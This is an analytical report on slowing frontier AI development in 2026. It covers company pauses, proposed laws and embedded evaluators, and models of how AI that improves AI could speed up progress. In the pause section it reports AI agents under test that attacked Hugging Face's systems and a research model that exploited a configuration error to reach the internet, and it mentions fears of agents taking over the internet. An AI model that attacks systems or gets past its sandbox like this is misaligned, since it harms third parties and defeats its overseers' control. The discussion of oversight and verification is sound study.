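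It is much less clear that China's government has the same goal. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for building superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025. The government could also have a secret programme, or might change its aims if it thought the United States was close to a decisive advantage.

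China's goal matters because, in RAND's model, a country has reason to accelerate only if coming first is worth much more to it than coming second. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, it has less to gain from coming first than American officials assume, and those officials could be creating the race they fear. But Chinese developers might reach dangerous capabilities soon after American ones, whatever their government intends. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

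### Slowdowns and promises so far

OpenAI announced the first notable slowdown on 18 August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also seen early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross its "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

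OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and tests continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. 刘 reports that the new monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity and uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors.

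OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September, the second such pause, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

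These pauses are evidence that a slowdown is possible despite competition. OpenAI paused even though it was behind its main rival in revenue. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would accept a lasting disadvantage. Each followed an accident and lasted about as long as the repairs. Altman still expected new models soon and said that the August pause would affect only later ones. OpenAI did not answer questions about when the slowdown had begun, according to Daily Maverick's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Some commenters quoted by 刘 suspected that safety could become an excuse for a training run that was going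 badly, and outsiders cannot tell whether a pause is for safety or because of a failing run.

Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that all developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities. He had not supported this in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Studying them would have been like investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

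1. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer gives a team of outside experts lasting access to its offices and systems, much as an employee would have.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei noted that some forms of the second would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Parekh writes that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft replied favourably within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dissented and Washington called the idea a hoax. The favourable replies are not binding, but they suggest that each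 company might slow down if the others did. Racing and slowing down could then both be equilibria, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarises its five principles:

- *Risk assessments* whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and not only before its release.
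- *Testing and auditing* by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- *Embedded evaluators* in every frontier developer, on the model of bank supervisors.
- *A speed limit* on the use of new models to build better ones.
- *Capability thresholds* that a model may cross only if its safety and security have improved to match.

At the same time, Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Six weeks is very substantial in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few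 months apart. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, though a single morning's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

The White House, which had been so dismissive in September, signed the Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on the 29th of that month. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Few of the recent measures oblige anyone to slow down:

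| Measure (2026) | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on pacing by employees of frontier developers (July) | A public statement | Nobody |
| OpenAI's pauses (August and September) | Two weeks and 11 days without some kinds of training | OpenAI, for as long as it chose |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic (September) | Lasting access for outside experts | Anthropic, by its own promise |
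| US–China dialogue (September) | Talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | The two governments, with no limit on development |
| White House Accord (September) | Internal safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Anthropic's delays (November) | A later start for the next model, and a wait before new models help to build others | Anthropic, which calls them experiments |
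| Amodei's five principles (November) | A draft outline for a law | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |

Congress may become more willing to act. The legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January and their leaders support AI rules, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Stanton expects a cool response from the White House. Some legislators want to go beyond pacing. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight exists.

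The dialogue between the two governments has led to little, and their statements about the November meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen don't limit what anyone may build. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

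### Evaluators, speed limits and a halt

Among people who accept the five-step argument, Amodei wants to slow AI development, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop it. Both proposals need a way to check that competitors are complying.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies would mainly check whether other promises are being kept. They could read training logs, watch tests and report incidents, including for models that the companies never release. Fudenberg and Koh suggested such evaluators because rivals would then learn of hidden progress sooner. Evaluators would not reveal a secret project in a company or country that does not admit them.

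Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he points out that bank supervisors can do their job because the law places them in banks, under threat of heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff will eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators whom the company pays well will depend on it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

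The objection is strong against evaluators whom a company invites and can send away, but weaker against Amodei's November version, which would make evaluators mandatory and let testers block training. A law would still have to settle who hires the evaluators and who pays them, perhaps through a levy on the whole industry. Evaluators also learn a great deal from employees, who may say less after the firings at OpenAI if they think talking could get them fired.

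Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This "speed limit" is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He proposes a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

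A simple example shows how much the length matters. Suppose that a new model doubles the speed of research, and that researchers use the previous model, at half that speed, until the wait is over. The time to build the next model is then:

| Length of the wait | If the next model would otherwise take 90 days | If it would otherwise take 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97 days | 27 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 40 days |
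| 90 days | 135 days | 40 days |

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait adds only a week to a 90-day cycle, because work continues at half speed during the wait. The same wait has a proportionally larger effect when cycles are shorter, which is when slowing down would be most useful. But no wait can more than double the length of a cycle in this example, because the previous model remains available. Waits of this kind slow the acceleration of AI development but don't limit how capable AI can become.

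Checking compliance would require records of which model worked on which project. Anthropic's rule exempts safety and security research, but this is hard to separate from other work, since making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Regulators would also need to define when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one. Otherwise, a company could describe each new model as a minor update.

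Yudkowsky and Soares think that no amount of care with present methods would make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky's TIME article called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would set a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use for training, lower it as algorithms improve, track every AI chip sold, and be willing to destroy a forbidden data centre by air strike. His book with Soares suggests requiring international monitoring for anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, or equivalent hardware. It also proposes making it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods.

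A halt is easier to verify than a slowdown in one respect, because inspectors would not have to judge whether a piece of research counts as safety work. They could count chips, which only a few companies can make, and look for data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Ideas are far harder to police. A better algorithm fits on a laptop, and each improvement lets a smaller, less visible cluster do what used to require a large one. The limit on computing power therefore has to keep falling, and monitoring has to cover more and more ordinary computers. Threatening air strikes on a data centre is also dangerous, because its owner might have nuclear weapons.

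### The case against slowing down

The most common objection to democracies slowing down is that an authoritarian state would then build powerful AI first. Amodei makes this objection to a full stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He fears an AI-equipped dictatorship with total surveillance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts the worry but agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can hold China back in the meantime.

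How much time could that lead buy? Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction g of full speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese draw level after

T = L / (1 − g) months.

Suppose the Americans lead by L months and slow to a fraction g of their original speed, while the Chinese continue at that original speed. When the Chinese catch up after T months, the Americans have made gT months' worth of progress, so the slowdown has gained them T − gT months, which equals L. With a lead of 12 months and half speed, for example, the Chinese catch up after 24 months. The Americans have done 12 months' work in that time, so they have gained 12 months. A gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead, but it gains no more time in total.

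If the lead is six to twelve months, democracies that slow down alone gain at most that much time before it is gone. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, which his second step can hardly provide by itself. China would have to slow down too, whether by agreement, because it lacks chips, or because its developers rely on copying American advances. The third step, which he presents as the hardest, is therefore almost essential to his plan. Tighter export controls could make that step even harder by giving Beijing a reason to refuse.

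Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that risks on this scale cross the borders of any coalition. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the idea that safety depends on America staying ahead. Proponents of the five-step argument can reply more simply that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which country builds it. Staying ahead of an authoritarian state protects people from that state's use of a controllable AI, but it does not prevent an uncontrollable one from causing human extinction or the loss of all life.

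Delay also means more deaths from diseases that AI could have cured. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would result in 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4 percent of the 8 billion people now alive. By this crude count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk above 10 percent, as Hubinger does, could easily believe that a year's delay would lower it by that much.

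By the same calculation, a twenty-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. It could do that by removing most of a 10 percent risk, but not if the risk was 2 percent to begin with. The case for delay would be much stronger if the calculation counted future generations or the value of other species. The calculation also overstates the harm of slowing down, because doctors and scientists would still have the models that already exist. But it would count against a slowdown that only let a less careful developer take the lead, since people would die during the delay without anyone becoming safer.

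Others object that nobody could check compliance. This is largely true today, but pacing only requires inspectors to catch a cheat before it gains a decisive lead. The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations to begin a process on verification before the next big jump in capability, and to draw on decades of experience with arms control between rivals that distrusted each other. But arms inspectors mostly counted physical objects, so the precedent is encouraging for chips and data centres and much less so for software.

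Slowing down may also suit the companies already in front, since they would keep their lead if everyone slowed down together. Karpf thinks that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and that its proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Amodei nearly concedes this when he promises that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares, and that the company can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. It has already done so once, when it removed the pause pledge.

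The support from Altman and Musk counts somewhat against the suspicion, since their companies would be freezing themselves in second place or lower. The proposed law would also spare small companies, because it applies only at or near the frontier. Amodei even asks for two rules that would burden Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies that follow the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

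None of this answers Karpf's central complaint, that an industry should not shape its own regulation even if its leaders mean well. Coxon says much the same from inside the industry, writing that the final stage of the race "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat software. Their objection is a reason for legislators to set the pace rather than for no one to set it.

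### Which choices are ill-advised

Whether it is unwise to keep building AI depends on how large one thinks the risk is. Yudkowsky and Soares consider every frontier training run a mistake. Someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely would see the pauses of 2026 as an expensive precaution. Amodei holds that AI can be built safely with enough care, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His view supports continuing at a slower speed. It is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's admission that there is no plan yet, unless Anthropic slows down enough to find one.

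Even someone who accepts Anthropic's assumptions can criticize its decision to stay at the very front of AI development. Anthropic hopes its competitors will copy its good practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". But he concedes that this still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence to set an example, which leads others to race too. Amodei answers that the leader has more influence over what the other companies do. Nobody has measured whether that extra influence outweighs the added pressure to race.

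Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February but published its plan for a joint slowdown only in September. Its judgement about rivals was easier to defend than its decision to drop the pledge. If rivals really would have taken the lead, stopping alone might have achieved little. But a promise to stop if the others did would have addressed the worry about being left behind, and it might have brought September's favourable replies several months earlier.

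The American government's position is the hardest to justify. Leading developers have said they would slow down together, and some need legal permission to do so. Officials who think the risk is real should want to grant that permission. Those who mainly fear China could still allow a slowdown short enough to preserve the American lead. Only someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that any regulation would do more harm than good, has a consistent reason to refuse.

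Preparing for verification would be wise on almost anyone's assumptions. It takes years to train inspectors, set up chip registers and develop ways to measure capability, and doing so does not oblige anyone to slow down. A government that intends to race would still want to know what its rivals are doing. Without these preparations, a government that later decided to stop could not make sure that others had stopped too.

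## How AI that improves AI could speed up progress

Good had the idea behind premise 3 before his famous 1965 paper. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton". People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

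Some of his side remarks have held up better than his predicted date. He pointed out that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He also expected that the first two such machines might be American and Russian. He wanted there to be only one eventually, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between machines.

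In 1965 Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that this does not follow. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may depend on something that AI cannot supply, so even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements will not necessarily come faster.

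Here, "intelligence explosion" means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for AI capabilities that become infinite within a finite time, which is a much stronger claim.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose that a developer has a model that does AI research as well as its best staff. The loop then runs as follows:

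1. The developer runs many copies of the model, which propose ideas, write code and carry out experiments.
2. Some of this work leads to better algorithms, training data or code.
3. The developer uses these to train a successor or upgrade the existing model.
4. The same hardware can now run more AI researchers, if each needs less compute, or better ones, if the new model is more capable.
5. The larger or better workforce returns to step 1.

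The first workforce of AI researchers could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it could match 20 million human researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way, while frontier developers employ only thousands. The estimate uses the roughly 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that OpenAI's hardware can generate a day. It divides that figure by the 500,000 or so tokens that models produced in one set of AI research tests, in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day.

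The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more compute to run than today's models, which may be optimistic. If it is right, a discovery that halves the compute each AI researcher needs would let the same chips run 40 million AI researchers instead of 20 million.

Other technologies also help improve themselves. Engineers use today's chips to design the next ones, for example. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over. A better model changes the pace only slightly while people do nearly all the research, but once AI does most of it, each advance speeds up most of the work. This feedback loop therefore strengthens gradually, before AI research is fully automated.

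### Software, chip design and chip factories

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops whose cycles differ greatly in length. The last column below gives the paper's very rough estimates of how much each loop could multiply *effective compute* before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as extra hardware.

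| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay in each turn | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training | About three months to train a new frontier model, much less to upgrade an existing one | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at the companies that design chips and chip-making machines | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | A millionfold |
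| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials | Years to build a factory | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software loop first, because the work is entirely digital and AI companies have all the data about how they do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on skills that experts pass on in person, and chip production would need advanced robots.

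They think the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories require, twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. So progress could still speed up later even if the software loop stalled. But this would probably take years to start, and it would be hard to miss because it would involve mines, power plants and factories in many countries.

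The software loop matters most to the five-step argument because it could compress years of progress into months without waiting for construction. It could also run entirely inside one company's data centres, where rivals and governments would see little of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress of this kind makes it hard for rivals to agree on a slower pace.

Cunningham and colleagues add a financial feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips are used to make still better AI. This is already happening, but each cycle is slowed by the wait for more chips.

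### The growth equation

Most analyses of the software loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of the technology. For AI it usually means efficiency, the amount of research work that AI does per unit of compute.
- *dA/dt* is the speed at which A rises.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
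- *λ* (lambda) is how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way.
- *β* (beta) is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is above 0, the percentage shrinks as A rises.
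- *δ* (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

For machines, λ may be greater than 1, although economists usually assume it is at most 1. Solomonoff (1985) argued in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* that the parts of one large machine could share their thoughts in full detail, whereas human scientists have to put theirs into words. Doubling the machine's size would then more than double its scientific output.

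With a fixed human staff, progress slows. If λ = 1, β = 2/3 and A first doubles in six months, the second doubling takes 9.5 months, the third takes 15, and the first ten take about 86 years in total. Growth in the number of researchers has prevented this slowdown in the past.

If AI does the research, better software increases the number of researchers by itself. AI labour equals compute times efficiency:

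L = C · A

Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which A rises per unit of time:

growth rate = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the exponent λ − β is positive, so the growth rate rises as A rises. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Each doubling of A also doubles the AI workforce. If r is above 1, doubling cumulative effort therefore more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling of effort arrives sooner even though it requires twice as much research. If r is below 1, the workforce less than doubles, and the next doubling arrives later.

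The letter r can cause confusion here because Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere.

In this model, compute affects how fast progress is but not whether it accelerates. With λ = 1, halving compute (C) makes every doubling take twice as long. A cap on hardware, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would slow the loop, but an accelerating loop would keep accelerating unless the cap kept falling.

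### How much r matters

Each doubling of A takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The table gives examples in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1.25 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ord's r (the exponent on A) | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 |
| First three doublings, in months | 6, 7.1, 8.5 | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 4.8, 3.8 |
| Tenth doubling, in months | 28.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
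| All ten doublings, in months | 148 | 60 | 26 |

If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, and the tenth takes three weeks. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the first ten take more than 12 years in total.

Ten doublings multiply A by about 1,000. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold gain in effective compute has recently produced one jump in ability like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models. If gains in software efficiency had the same effect, the first such jump would take 26 months at r = 1.5, the second less than three months, and the third about eight days. At r = 0.8, the second jump would take another 70 years. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the historical record does not yet show which case is closer to the truth.

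The starting speed can matter as much as r. Suppose automating research immediately makes progress six times as fast, so the first doubling takes one month. Even with r = 0.8, ten doublings then take about 25 months, slightly less than in the accelerating case, where the first doubling took six months. Years of progress could arrive in months even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating, although progress would soon slow.

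### Generation time and the road to infinity

At r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only 29 months. A would then be infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and infers that some factor missing from the equation must take over earlier. Even an eight-day jump is suspicious, because training a new model takes three months.

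Ord first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the workforce grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. The speed of progress is then proportional to A · log(A). The growth rate keeps rising forever, but A is always finite.

If A rises at speed f(A), a small step dA takes a time of dA / f(A). There is a singularity only if the times for all the steps from today's level to infinity add up to a finite total. In the standard equation, the total is finite whenever progress accelerates, so every acceleration appears to lead to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a side effect of the equation's form.

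In a continuous equation like this one, growth rarely accelerates forever while staying finite. The standard equation assumes that each improvement starts helping immediately. Once the model includes the *generation time*, which is how long an AI system needs to produce its improved successor, growth that accelerates forever but stays finite becomes the normal case.

A model that Solomonoff proposed in 1985 shows why the delay matters. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that once artificial computer scientists matched the human ones in number, it would halve in two. In Ord's simplified version, every doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the digital researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. The total time is

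2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and computing speed is infinite at the end of the fourth year.

A more realistic version assumes that no turn can take less than three months, the length of a training run. The turns then last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later turn also lasts 3 months. By the end of the fourth year, speed has doubled five times, so it is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. After that, it rises 16-fold every year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

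If each round of AI improving AI takes the same amount of time, growing gains can't make total progress infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain. Suppose each round takes three months and the gains grow from doubling to a factor of 4, then 8, then 16. The total gain is 1,024-fold after one year and, if the pattern continues, about 69 billion-fold after two.

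Ord proves that a singularity in such a model requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up without limit. Generation times that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite total if they shrink too slowly. If generations last 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on, about 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years, but no finite period can hold infinitely many. The condition on the gains is much easier to meet, because adding the same small amount in every generation is enough.

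Each round of AI improving AI could be shorter than the time needed to train a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues point out that developers can keep upgrading the same model, and that more efficient training would let a system reach a given level of ability sooner. Some upgrades to the software around a model take only seconds. Ord replies that these quick changes cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably stop producing gains if the model itself stayed the same. Davidson and colleagues agree that training time would eventually limit the pace, but they still think it conceivable that effective compute could one day double daily, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

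Ord thinks progress could plausibly go through three stages. It would first speed up as machines take over from people and the generation time falls. It would then continue at a high but steady exponential rate, because the generation time would have reached its minimum. Finally, it would level off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

A waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days would also set a minimum time between new models. If every developer had to observe it, a series of new models could not produce a singularity. This protection is weak, because 26 such periods fit into a year. If each new model doubled efficiency, the gain over a year would be 67 million-fold.

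Regulators could not easily tell from a short record which kind of growth they were seeing. If AI improved by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the third, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but that pattern could continue forever without a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that developers might have to report their generation times, which show how much further the loop could speed up.

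Whether growth is infinite or just very fast matters less to the five-step argument than it sounds. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year. People would have a tenth of the time to notice and fix mistakes.

### More researchers or better ones?

Almost all of these calculations treat A as efficiency. They describe how the same hardware could do more research of the kind AI can already do, and Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. Good instead imagined a series of machines that each think better than the last.

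More workers can't always replace better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

Tadepalli's own model keeps the same growth equation but divides research into many tasks. Higher efficiency provides more AI labour for the tasks AI can do, and higher capability lets AI do more of the tasks. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the work and only people can do the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportion, moving all human researchers to the remaining tenth speeds up research at most tenfold, however many AI researchers there are. If doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another, to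 the degree Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the limit is about 370-fold.

A lasting acceleration requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If AI learns new tasks but each unit of compute does no more work than before, the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks.

This omission may also make the standard models underestimate progress. Chan and colleagues note that if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a genius, a gain in intelligence could be worth more than the equations assume. Ord similarly notes that AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency and would presumably choose the better mix, so an efficiency model gives roughly a lower limit on what they could achieve.

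Acceleration may also be temporary if AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". If two processes each use half of the compute and AI makes only one more efficient, overall efficiency can at most double, even if the improved process no longer needs any compute.

They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. Developers can check within hours whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise this work cheaply, whereas research in biology often has to wait for slow and costly experiments. An AI could therefore become very good at making AI more efficient without becoming equally good at medicine, engineering or persuasion. To threaten people or the living world, it would need some of those other abilities, which a high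 value of A does not guarantee.

One common way to measure AI is by the length of the tasks it can complete, and even an infinite score on this measure could be a modest achievement. Ord compares the measure to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A machine that fails once in 100 hours scores 100, and one that never fails scores infinity. An AI with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or at original thought if the test did not measure them.

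We also cannot infer from the rate of progress where progress will stop. Ord lists several possible ceilings, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, a lack of training data in some fields, and the limits of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems far ahead. Good considered a ceiling in 1962 but thought it unlikely. Davidson and colleagues think that software could become about ten million times as efficient at learning as the human brain, though they are very uncertain about this figure. They also find it plausible that a software explosion would slow down after a thousandfold gain. By their conversion, that gain would equal one more jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even if it took only a few weeks.

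## The evidence on whether an intelligence explosion will happen

AI systems already do much of the work at the companies that build them, and at least one of those companies seems to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. Whether this speed-up could grow into an intelligence explosion depends on the returns to research, r, and on several obstacles that the growth equation leaves out.

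### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The figure leaves out scripts and experimental code, and it doesn't show who decided what to build.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led about 26 percent of research work of all kinds in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Leading a task meant doing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

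IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chats and documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken it over. An AI was therefore judging its own role, and outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic published only the totals. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change. If many tasks were just short of counting as AI-led in March, a modest improvement could have moved them all past that threshold.

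METR instead measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon of Anthropic's models rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. At that rate, 16 hours would become about seven months of full-time work by mid-2028. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which a seven-month research project often lacks.

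### Why more code need not mean faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

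Even useful code speeds up only part of the work. Suppose that programming takes 40 percent of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 60 + 5 = 65 percent as long as before, so the team works about 1.5 times as fast. Instant programming would raise this to only 1.7 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

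In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since METR has found that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

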